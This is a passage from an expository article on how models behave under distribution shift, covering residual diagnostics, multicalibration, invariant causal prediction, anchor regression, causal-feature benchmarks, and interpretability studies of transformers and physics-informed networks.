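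To get this number from data, the grower would have to know that the curve stays straight out to a dose of 5. If doses are normally distributed, fewer than one pot in three million had a dose that high in the first season. The density ratio is w(c) = exp(5c − 12.5), so one pot with a dose of 5 would count as much as 270,000 pots with a dose of 2.5.

No estimated curve is exactly flat, so it helps to know how much a small departure can matter. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

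|E_new[R]| ≤ √E[w(C)²] × √E[m(C)²].

The second factor is the typical height of the curve. When the mean dose moves by half a standard deviation, the first factor is 1.13, so a nearly flat curve is good evidence that the average error will be small. When the mean dose moves by 5 standard deviations, the first factor is about 270,000, and the bound is too loose to be useful.

Large errors in both directions can also average to zero. The mean squared error after the shift is E[w(C) q(C)], where q(c) is the average squared residual at dose c. Suppose a model has a flat curve but a residual variance of 0.01 + 0.03c², which averages 0.04 in the first season. After the mean dose moves to 5, the mean squared error is 0.79, almost twenty times as large, while the mean error is still zero. An analyst can check for this by also plotting the squared residuals against C. If that plot is level, the mean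 squared error is the same under every shift in the causal variable.

The identity fails if the relation between the inputs and the dose changes, because the curve then changes too. The model that uses dose and shelf position has a flat curve, so moving the mean dose to 5 leaves its mean error at zero. If the next assistant also starts from the other end of the shelves, the curve becomes m(c) = c and the mean error is 5. If the mean dose had stayed at 0, the mean error would be zero even after the reversal.

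### Testing many functions of the inputs

The same argument works for any *covariate shift*, which is a change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the distribution of the outcome given the inputs unchanged. The new mean error is E[w(X) R], where w(X) is now the ratio of the inputs' new joint density to their old one, and nobody can check every possible w.

In *HappyMap*, Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023) describe a more practical requirement called *multiaccuracy*, under which |E[h(X) R]| must be at most a small tolerance α for every function h in a chosen collection. A residual curve is flat exactly when E[h(C) R] = 0 for every function h of the causal variable, so multiaccuracy extends the residual plot to functions of several inputs. *Multicalibration* is stricter because h can also depend on the prediction. Computer scientists introduced multicalibration as a fairness condition,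 where h indicates membership in a demographic group.

The extended check can find errors that the plot misses. Suppose a model receives both the dose C and the pot number S = C + u, and learns f = (C + S)/2, although the best predictor is C alone. The residual R = e − u/2 has no slope against dose. But h = S − C equals u, so E[hR] = −0.02. Regressing the residuals on h gives a slope of −0.5, and adding −0.5h to the model corrects it to C. Without this correction, R² would fall from 0.95 to −0.01 when the new employee reversed the numbers.

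The correction is one round of a procedure that Ye and Li (2026) analyze in *Multicalibration Boosting*. For a model that minimizes squared error, it works as follows:

1. Fit a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the residuals on one part of the held-out data. This model is the auditor.
2. On another part, measure how strongly the auditor's output correlates with the residuals.
3. If the correlation exceeds the tolerance, add a fraction of the auditor's output to the original model and return to step 1.
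4. Otherwise, stop.

Ye and Li prove that, with enough data, the procedure stops after finitely many rounds if the auditor always finds at least a fixed fraction of the largest remaining correlation. The final model then approximately meets the condition for every function the auditor could build by adding its outputs together. These functions can form a much larger collection than the auditor's own.

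They also show that this limits the mean error in a new population. If that population weights the old cases in proportion to some non-negative h in the collection, the mean error is at most α/E[h(X)]. For example, h could be 1 for a group that makes up 5% of the training population and 0 for everyone else. With α = 0.01, the mean error in a new population consisting only of that group is at most 0.2, so protecting small groups requires a small α. If no function in the collection matches the ratio of the new density to the old, the bound grows with the distance between that ratio and the closest function.

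Kim and colleagues (2022) called this property *universal adaptability*. They compared it with propensity scoring, in which an analyst uses data from the new population to estimate how likely each case is to come from it, then reweights the old outcomes accordingly. A multicalibrated model can estimate the new population's average outcome about as well, even if no one saw that population in advance. According to Ye and Li, such models have matched and often beaten propensity scoring in experiments.

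In Ye and Li's simulations, a random forest often had a lower mean squared error than a linear model but larger average errors within demographic groups. Auditing finer groups reduced these errors, but it could slightly raise the overall error when each group contained few cases. Without separate corrections for each group, an auditor that could only add a constant to each band of predictions barely reduced the overall and group errors, while auditors that used trees or linear functions reduced both much more.

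All of this assumes a covariate shift, but reversing the shelves changes how growth depends on the inputs, so it is not a covariate shift. When S is a shelf position, (C + S)/2 is already the best predictor on the training distribution, so boosting does not change it.

### Comparing residuals across environments

To detect an unstable relation like the one between shelf position and growth, an analyst needs data in which it has already changed. *Invariant causal prediction*, which Bühlmann (2018) reviews in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, compares residuals from several environments, such as countries or seasons. The method assumes that the environment affects the outcome only through its causes. Given those causes, the outcome then has the same distribution everywhere, and so do the residuals of a regression on them. The economist Trygve Haavelmo recognized this in 1943. Invariant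 causal prediction works in the opposite direction, from stable residuals to causes:

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, regress the outcome on that subset and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals are the same in every environment.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Report the inputs that appear in all of them.

If the assumptions hold and each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, there is at least a 95% probability that every reported input is a cause.

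Suppose the grower's first assistant shelves the plants carefully, with an error variance of 0.04, and the second carelessly, with a variance of 0.16. The grower also uses heavier doses in the second season. A regression on dose alone leaves the residual e in both seasons, so it passes. When the regression uses both inputs, the best weight on shelf position falls from 0.5 in the first season to 0.2 in the second, so it fails. Shelf position alone fails too, as does the empty subset, because average growth has risen. The method reports dose as a cause and rejects the regression on both inputs, even though its residual plot would have been flat within either season.

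If the doses had been the same in both seasons, growth would have had the same distribution in both, and the empty subset would also have passed. That subset contains no inputs, so the method would have identified no causes. Bühlmann notes that the method generally finds more causes when the environments are more numerous and varied, and that its guarantee holds even if they don't differ at all, because it then identifies no causes.

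In a linear model, the causal coefficients minimize the largest mean squared error over all environments that leave the mechanism behind the outcome unchanged. With any other coefficients, the residual contains a nonzero linear combination of the inputs, so large enough shifts in those inputs can make the error arbitrarily large.

### Anchor regression and bounded shifts

Real shifts are rarely arbitrarily large, and protecting a model against shifts of any size lowers its accuracy in ordinary conditions. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a compromise that protects against shifts up to a chosen size.

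An *anchor* is a variable that influences the system without being influenced by it, such as a location or an experimental batch. For any linear predictor, we can split the residual into the part that the anchor A predicts, E[R | A], and the rest. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients that minimize

E[(R − E[R | A])²] + γ E[(E[R | A])²].

When γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that the anchor predicts. If the causal variable is an anchor, E[R | A] is the residual curve, and the second term is γ times its mean squared height, E[m(C)²].

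Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this weighted sum equals the largest mean squared error that a certain set of shifts can produce. In a linear system with a single anchor A, R = kA + η, where η is independent of A. If the anchor takes new values A′, the mean squared error becomes k²E[A′²] + E[η²]. If E[A′²] is at most γE[A²], the largest possible error is γk²E[A²] + E[η²], which is the weighted sum.

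Suppose Model 1 has a mean squared error of 1.0, of which the anchors explain 0.1, and Model 2 has an error of 1.2, of which they explain 0.02. At γ = 10, the worst-case error is 0.9 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.9 for Model 1 and 1.18 + 10 × 0.02 = 1.38 for Model 2, so the less accurate model is safer. The worst-case errors are equal at γ = 3.5, so the choice depends on how large a shift the analyst expects.

Predicting with the causal coefficient is often too conservative. In an example by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, where the anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden confounder, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, but least squares gives X a coefficient of 1.67 because X also contains information about H. The table shows the mean squared errors these equations imply when A is fixed at a new value.

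| Method | Coefficient | Error in training | Error at A = 1.8 | Error at A = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal coefficient has a lower error than least squares only when the anchor moves beyond 2, and a lower error than anchor regression only beyond about 3.5. In another example, where the shift affects the hidden confounder, the causal coefficient has a larger error than the alternatives at every shift strength.

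The theorem assumes that all relations are linear and that the noise is independent of the anchors. It also assumes that future shifts push the variables in the same directions as the anchors did in training, and that the coefficients connecting the variables stay the same.

Nothing else in the grower's example influences the dose, so the dose can serve as an anchor. Moving the mean dose to 5 raises the dose's mean square from 1 to 26, and the worst-case error of the pot-number model rises from 0.078 to 0.115. The model that uses dose and shelf position has a flat curve, so its worst-case error is 0.02 for every γ. But its error is 1.10 after the next assistant reverses the shelves. The theorem doesn't apply to this reversal because the reversal changes a coefficient.

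A model can be robust to changes in an anchor and still have the wrong causal effects. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which socioeconomic status (the anchor, A) affects both current health (X) and later health (Y). If every effect equals 1, then X = A + noise and Y = X + A + noise. A model that predicts 2X has residuals that are independent of A, so its residual curve is flat, and no change in socioeconomic status can increase its error. But if a treatment raised current health by 1, later health would rise by 1, while the model would predict a rise of 2.

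Oberst and colleagues mainly study cases in which the analyst has only a noisy record of the anchors. The noise makes the penalty too small. If noise accounts for half of the record's variance, the anchors appear to explain 0.05 of Model 1's error instead of 0.1, and the calculated worst case at γ = 10 falls from 1.9 to 1.45. A residual plot against a poorly measured cause is too flat for the same reason. The analyst generally can't tell from the data how noisy a single record is, but two records with independent errors are enough to recover the correct penalty.

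### Causal features in new places

According to this theory, causal predictors should do best when shifts are large enough. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested these predictors under shifts that occur in real datasets. They used 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covers several domains, so they could train a model on some and test it on another. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are racial groups.

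The inputs were sorted using published research and expert advice. A feature was labelled causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. The broader set of arguably causal features also includes those whose effect is uncertain or may run in both directions. In the diabetes task, education and past smoking are causal. Diet is only arguably causal, because people often change what they eat after a diagnosis. High blood pressure is *anti-causal*, meaning it is a consequence of the outcome.

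Strict selection left few features in many tasks, as these examples show:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, using methods from boosted trees to neural networks. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new one, within error bars. Models with the arguably causal features were also more accurate than models with only the causal features in all 16. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

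Using only the causal features didn't reduce the drop in accuracy either, except for hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the most common label. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all the features. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain.

Nastl and Hardt also tested methods designed to find stable relations. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, invariant risk minimization and four similar methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks on which they ran it.

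Some features may have been misclassified, so the study trained another 468,000 models to check. These runs removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of the features in each task. The result held in every task except ASSISTments, where the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. Removing the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in the new domain there. That skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so the exception doesn't help the case for causal features.

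### Why the causal features lost

Nastl and Hardt argue that the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, but they don't claim to have refuted it. They also offer a simple explanation for their result. If the domains differ only in how often each combination of inputs occurs, the classifier that is best in one domain is best in all of them. This is again a covariate shift, and under such a shift there is no reason to exclude a useful feature from a model.

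Another explanation is that datasets rarely contain all the causes, and the theory guarantees stability only for a model that uses them all. *When Shifts Happen* (Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the result to shifts in hidden confounders. A feature that doesn't affect the outcome can still help prediction if it contains information about a confounder.

Suppose growth also depends on the temperature T, measured from its average, so that Y = C + T + e. T has a variance of 1 and is independent of dose, and the inputs include a thermometer reading B = T + u. Heating the thermometer wouldn't affect the plants, so the reading is not a cause of growth. If T averages 5 next summer, a model that uses only the dose has a mean error of 5, compared with about 0.19 for a model that adds 0.96B.

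Abbavaram and colleagues report accuracies for Nastl and Hardt's three groups of features. With boosted trees, accuracy in the new domain was 69.9% for the causal features, 76.7% for the arguably causal features and 77.0% for all features. Accuracy in the training domains was 81.2%, 84.8% and 85.2%, so it dropped most for the causal features. With a neural network, the arguably causal features did slightly better in the new domain than the full set, at 73.8% against 73.3%. A moderately selective set of features can therefore do as well as the full set.

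Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, question whether Nastl and Hardt's study tested causal features at all. Machlanski and colleagues examined three tasks in which the features labelled causal did especially badly. Many of the features whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains were ones Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age in a task about public health insurance. For many features labelled non-causal, the relation hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured confounders distorted the relations.

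This explains the result well but offers little reassurance to someone choosing features. Nastl and Hardt used the research and expert advice that an analyst would normally have, and the features they chose were still unstable.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which the causal model predicts better after the distribution shifts. The outcome is y = ax + s·b·r + noise, where they call x the causal feature and r the non-causal ones. The value of s changes from 1 in training to −1 in testing. With a single r, and with a, b and all variances equal to 1, the model that uses both features has a mean squared error of 1 in training and 5 in testing. The model that uses only x has an error of 2 in both. But r has the same role in the equation as x, so the simulation mainly shows that relying on a relation that reverses harms prediction, whether or not the relation is causal.

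Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more optimistically that causes stay predictive under interventions while shortcuts fail, and that causal reasoning can therefore reduce the conflict between accuracy and robustness. They support this with case studies from the literature and a simulation. Nastl and Hardt had instead asked for real benchmark datasets on which causal methods do better. They suggest looking at predictions of deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and of hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

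Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ordinary training often performs better. Analysts can rarely identify the stable features from the available data, and even when they can, those features may predict poorly in the new place. Kostin and colleagues therefore study what an analyst can gain from a few labelled cases from that place.

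In Kostin and colleagues' skin cancer example, the analyst knows the causes but doesn't know whether one of the symptoms appears differently in the new population. This leaves two candidate models, one with the symptom and one without. Suppose instead there are M candidates, and the best one's mean squared error in the new population is at least Δ lower than any other's. For linear regression with enough training data, Kostin and colleagues prove that the analyst needs on the order of log(M)/Δ labelled cases to benefit from the best candidate. They also prove that no method can reliably manage with fewer. Simple cross-validation may need on the order of log(M)/Δ².

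Large shifts tend to make Δ large, which is when causal knowledge helps most. After the new employee reverses the pot numbers, the mean squared error is 3.92 for the pot-number model and 0.04 for the dose model, so a handful of labelled pots would be enough to choose between them. If the errors differed by only 0.01, the grower would need hundreds of times as many pots.

### What average accuracy hides

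Nastl and Hardt measured average accuracy, and a similar pattern appears when researchers compare many models on an old and a new dataset. Models that are more accurate on the old data are usually more accurate on the new data, and plotting one accuracy against the other often gives a nearly straight line. Researchers call this *accuracy on the line*, and many take it as a sign that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice.

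The pattern has exceptions. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a moon-shaped relation when the data contain a spurious correlation. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases where models that perform better in-distribution (ID) perform worse out-of-distribution (OOD). *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows one way this can happen, using images of coloured digits in which colour was a misleading clue and some training labels were wrong. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but one fell as the other rose when many were. They also rose together if training stopped before the models fitted the wrong labels perfectly.

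In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions inside ordinary benchmarks. Their method, OODSelect, searches the new data for a subset on which accuracy falls as accuracy on the old data rises. It found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some contained more than half of the new data. This pattern was not visible in accuracy on the whole dataset. A search like this could find some negative correlations by chance, but the examples in a subset often have something recognizable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

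These results are compatible with Nastl and Hardt's. Suppose the grower only wants to predict whether growth will be above average. The inputs are the pot number (error variance 0.04) and a very poor gauge (error variance 1). Next season, the new employee numbers a random 10% of the pots in reverse. The table compares the best model that uses only the gauge with the best model that uses both inputs.

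| Inputs | Residual slope against dose, as in training | Accuracy, as in training | Accuracy next season | Accuracy on reversed pots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge | 0.5 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Gauge and pot number | 0.04 | 91% | 83% | 9% |

Using both inputs gives the grower better average accuracy until the employee reverses about 20% of the pots. On the reversed pots, however, the model that was more accurate in training is far less accurate, and OODSelect searches for this pattern. The pot number improves average accuracy because the gauge is so poor. Many of Nastl and Hardt's causal features were also weak predictors, so the other features could improve average accuracy even if they misled the model in some cases.

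In this example, the model with the flatter residual curve has better average accuracy next season but nearly always fails on the reversed pots. A plot of held-out data from the first season does not show this. If the grower measures growth next season and plots the new residuals against dose, one pot in ten will fall along a separate line with a slope of 1.9.

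## Experiments in which the true function is known

Nobody knows the true function behind a real dataset, so a pattern in the residuals is only indirect evidence that a model has learned the wrong one. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the data themselves. If the outcome is Y = g(C) + e, where g is the true function and e is noise, the residual splits into two parts:

R = Y − f(X) = [g(C) − f(X)] + e.

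The part in brackets is the error in the learned function. Someone who knows g can calculate this error for every case, then check whether the learned function is wrong despite a flat plot, or whether a slope has a harmless cause.

Researchers have run experiments of this kind with a secret labelling rule, simulated planets, differential equations and a planted spurious feature. Most examined the model's internals or tested it on a new task, and none plotted residuals against one causal variable at a time. But the published rules and equations are usually enough to work out roughly what such a plot would have shown.

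### A secret rule on a grid of numbers

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper looks back on a contest from 2023. Casper had trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to label pairs of whole numbers x and y from 0 to 112. The challenge was to recover the labelling rule from the network. Casper later revealed it:

1. Divide the whole-number part of x^1.5 by 8, take the remainder, and subtract 5. This is the score.
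2. Add 3 to the score if x² < 200√y.
3. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
4. If the score is now below −3 and x + y < 133, add 5.5.
5. The label is 1 if the score is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

On a map with one row for each x, step 1 produces irregular horizontal bars, steps 2 and 3 produce curved boundaries, and step 4 produces a straight one. Neighbouring rows can look very different. For example, every label is 1 when x is 35, but when x is 36 the label is 1 only for y from 42 to 59.

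Casper trained the network on half of the 12,769 pairs. The network labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly and about 180 incorrectly, and roughly 160 of those mistakes are in the half it was not trained on. Casper published maps of the true and learned labels side by side and gave the hint that the mistakes all lie near curved boundaries.

Comparing the two maps is equivalent to plotting the residuals with both causes on the axes. A plot against x alone would show much less. Suppose that in row 36 the network puts the block of ones at 45 to 62 instead of 42 to 59. Three residuals are then +1 and three are −1, so the average for that row is zero even though both ends of the block are wrong. In row 30, the true label changes from 0 to 1 at y = 21. If the network's output changed at 24 instead, the average residual for that row would be 3/113, or about 0.03. A running average over neighbouring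 rows would make such small deviations even harder to see.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn, who won the contest in 2023, concluded that the network had largely memorized the shapes on the map. They began with attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. When they froze attention at its average setting, the network still labelled 92.7% of pairs correctly.

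With attention frozen, the network's internal state is a sum of one vector that depends on x and another that depends on y, apart from a constant. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that two of its 128 dimensions did most of the work. Each acts as a filter, which adds a number for x to a number for y and compares the sum with a threshold. The network's label is approximately 1 if

a₁(x) + b₁(y) > t₁ and a₂(x) + b₂(y) > t₂.

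Each of the four functions is a list of numbers, one for each possible input, with no obvious formula. The two filters joined by AND reproduce 97.9% of the frozen network's labels and 91.5% of the original network's.

They tested this account with causal scrubbing, which replaces the internal values that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with values from other inputs. The network kept about 94% of its performance. They also moved the internal state in random directions, and the two thresholds correctly predicted how the labels would change for small movements but not for large ones. These tests support the account as a description of most of the network's behaviour, but the network mislabels only 1.4% of pairs, so an account that loses about 6% of performance is too coarse to explain its mistakes.

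Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk" because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn hadn't recovered the rule and had argued that doing so from this network was intractable. Casper thought that the network labels a pair by interpolating from nearby ones, and that researchers should not expect to find neat programs inside neural networks. Nobody had explained why the network learned the irregular bars so well but made mistakes along the curves.

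Another researcher later analyzed the same network and disagreed, concluding that it does have a coherent method. It recognizes which pattern a row follows, such as all ones or zeros followed by ones, and then estimates where the label changes. Four neurons that the researcher picked by hand from the 1,024 in one layer reproduce 98.7% of the network's labels. Attention also matters more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had thought. Freezing all eight of the network's attention heads, which are separate copies of the mechanism, left 92.9% of its labels unchanged, and leaving one head unfrozen raised that to 97.1%.

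That head seems to carry imprecise information about y. A simple classifier could recover x every time from the internal state after attention, but y only 78% of the time. The network makes no mistakes in rows with a single label, some in rows where the label changes once, and more in rows where it changes twice. A network that represents y only roughly would make mistakes like these. But it should also make them along the straight boundary, and Casper saw them only along the curved ones. The later researcher admits that this account could be wrong too.

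A residual plot can't show which account is right, because both describe the same network with the same 180 mistakes, and residuals depend only on a network's predictions, not on how it computes them. The disagreement has no consequences for robustness in this case, because the network accepts only the numbers on the grid. If it could accept larger numbers, a network that had learned the formula might label them correctly, but a memorized map would contain no information about them.

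Casper's other challenge shows how much can depend on knowing the right causal variable. Casper trained an image classifier on handwritten digits whose labels depended only on their pixel-by-pixel distance from one reference image. The label was 1 for small and large distances and 0 for those in between. The classifier was about 96% accurate on test images. Plotting its residuals against that distance would probably have shown most mistakes near the two cutoffs, but few analysts would think to try that variable. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered the rule by examining the network. Casper had released the reference image as a hint, and one person used it to find the rule just by experimenting with inputs.

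### Accurate orbits, nonsensical forces

The mistakes on the grid were visible on a map, but when a model makes almost no mistakes, researchers need another way to find out what it has learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. In each, up to ten planets orbit a star under Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and r is the distance between them. The transformer receives past positions, but not masses or forces, and predicts the next positions.

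The model's R² on held-out solar systems was above 0.9999. Compared with a baseline that predicts no change in the planet's position, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times lower at one step ahead and about 1,000 times lower at 100 steps ahead.

A plot of the residuals against mass, distance or velocity would therefore have looked flat. The mean squared height of a residual curve can't exceed the mean squared residual, which here is less than 0.01% of the variance of the positions, so the typical height of the curve would be less than 1% of their standard deviation.

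Vafa and colleagues instead studied how the network learns new tasks. A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some functions over others when several fit the data equally well. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends only on its current state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should prefer functions of that state. The *inductive bias probe* tests this as follows:

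1. Create 100 small datasets. In each, the outcome is a different linear function of the state.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing its training on the new task.
3. Give all the copies the same new orbits and record their predictions.
4. For each pair of orbits, measure how similar the predictions are across the copies.
5. Compare the result with that of an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly.

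If the network used the state, it would make similar predictions for orbits with similar states, as the oracle does. But Vafa and colleagues found that the copies often made different predictions for similar states, and similar predictions for very different ones.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. For a larger test, they used about 10,000 simulated systems and then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of systems and never found Newton's law. Two of the results were F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)), neither of which contains the distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when they applied it to the predictions of a model that received the true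 state.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the network has not learned Newton's law. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If no short formula fits that function well, the search can easily return a different formula each time. The planets in the simulation weigh at most a thousandth as much as the Sun, so one of the two formulas above is practically constant, whichever symbol stands for the planet's mass.

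A residual plot would have been useful in the force task. Halving the distance between a planet and its star makes the true force four times as strong. If the predicted force does not depend on distance, the whole effect of distance remains in the residuals, just as the whole effect of fertiliser did when the grower assigned pot numbers at random. The formulas from symbolic regression contain similar information, because they also relate the network's predictions to the causal variables.

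The failure doesn't seem to be due to the details of the simulation. Vafa and colleagues trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/e^r. They also gave ten force magnitudes from an orbit of 450 observations to three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and much stronger models now exist, so this is weak evidence of what language models can do today.

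Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. A transformer trained on sequences of moves gave a legal move as its top prediction 99.9% of the time. But when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructed boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true ones. Two boards with the same legal moves are nearly interchangeable for a network that only has to predict legal moves, and residuals from that task would not show that the network had failed to distinguish them.

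A low score on the probe doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing useful about the Othello board. One score measures how consistently the copies treat move sequences that lead to the same board, and the other measures how well they distinguish different boards. The trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Yet the trained one was much better at learning related tasks. After fine-tuning, it identified which player had more pieces 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other.

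### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) identified three training choices that had prevented the network from learning Newton's law.

The first was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a vector that started out random. The vectors for neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than those for distant bins, so the network had to learn the layout of space from data. Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained network's vectors with a linear formula, and reached an R² of only 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds. The gravitational force depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from coordinates this distorted.

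In a simpler experiment with sine waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins, V, and the number of training observations, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15.

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

Using the coordinates directly avoids this problem, but small errors accumulate because the network has to use each prediction as an input for the next to predict a whole orbit. Simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct for small errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used coordinates predicted better than those that used bins at every training set size.

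These two changes still did not produce a network that relied on forces. The remaining choice was the context length, which is the number of past positions that the network can use. For a small time step Δt, Newton's laws imply that

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²,

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's current motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path toward the sun. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one, but only if the network can work out the acceleration.

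Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear formulas to recover physical quantities from their internal states. The table shows the approximate R² of the best formula.

| Context length | Gravitational force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the network represents the force almost perfectly. With 100, it seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue along the curve. Liu and colleagues call the first solution Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

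The Keplerian network predicts more accurately because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Its residuals would therefore be smaller overall on orbits like those in training, so an analyst who chose a network by its residuals would probably choose the one that represents forces less accurately.

A test with a disturbed orbit could distinguish the Newtonian network, which is based on forces, from the Keplerian network, which fits ellipses. For the Keplerian network, a planet's early positions are much like pot numbers, since they help to predict its next position only while the orbit stays the same. If a passing star pushed the planet onto a new ellipse, the Newtonian network's predictions should become accurate again within a couple of steps, while the Keplerian network would be fitting one ellipse to points from two. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based networks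 perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not run this kind of test.

Recovering the force from a network's internal state also doesn't prove that the network uses it. The task was easier than the original one because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass, whereas in the simulations by Vafa and colleagues the heaviest stars have ten times the mass of the lightest. A planet that passes through the same two positions will reach a different third position around a heavier star, so a network would need to see at least three positions to estimate the star's pull and predict the next one.

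*From Kepler to Newton* concludes that simple, general assumptions can be enough for a network to learn the correct model. But Liu and colleagues chose a context length of two because they knew that Newton's law requires two positions. Someone studying an unknown law wouldn't know which length to choose, and comparing prediction errors would lead them to the longer one.

### Solutions that satisfy the equation but are wrong

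When scientists know the governing equation, they can build it into a neural network's training. A *physics-informed neural network* learns to produce a function that satisfies a given differential equation, along with conditions at the boundary or the starting time. Its *equation residual* is the amount by which its output fails to satisfy the equation. Unlike a prediction residual, it can be computed without observed outcomes.

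Suppose one end of a metal rod is at 0 degrees and the other is at 100. Once the temperature u has settled, it satisfies the equation u″ = 0 and rises evenly along the rod. A constant temperature of 50 degrees also satisfies u″ = 0, so its equation residual is zero everywhere, and it violates only the conditions at the two ends. If we plot its prediction residuals against position, they form a straight line from −50 at the cold end to +50 at the hot end.

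Training can produce errors like this because it minimizes a sum of several terms and may reduce the equation residual while leaving a large error at the boundary. Koyamada and Ohtani (2026) give an example with heat conduction in *Comparison of Trefftz-Based PINNs and Standard PINNs Focusing on Structure Preservation*. Their network's equation residual was almost zero, but its temperatures were far from the exact solution. They call this failure *residual hallucination*. An ordinary network trained on correct temperatures did much better.

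A model can have small prediction errors and still be wrong in an important way. Koyamada and Ohtani also studied the magnetic field in a model of a helical fusion reactor. In the exact solution, each field line stays on one of a set of nested surfaces. They compared a standard physics-informed network with one built partly from *Trefftz functions*, which satisfy the equation exactly. Both had about the same mean squared error, but only the standard network's field lines crossed from one surface to another. The standard network similarly distorted the flow paths in a simulation of a swirling fluid.

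These prediction errors were small, so a plot of them against position might not have raised any concern. But tracing a field line takes many short steps, and small errors at each step can accumulate. The better test is to calculate what the prediction will be used for, in this case the path of the field line. Koyamada and Ohtani compared the paths by eye and didn't measure how often or how far the lines crossed. The network that used Trefftz functions also had an advantage, because the exact field satisfied the same equation as those functions.

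### Recovering a wrong coefficient

The equation can be wrong, for example because someone entered an outdated value for a coefficient or used the wrong units. The network will then solve the wrong equation, possibly very accurately. In *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) developed an audit that recovers the coefficient from the trained network without retraining it or comparing its output with data.

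One of their examples is Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow:

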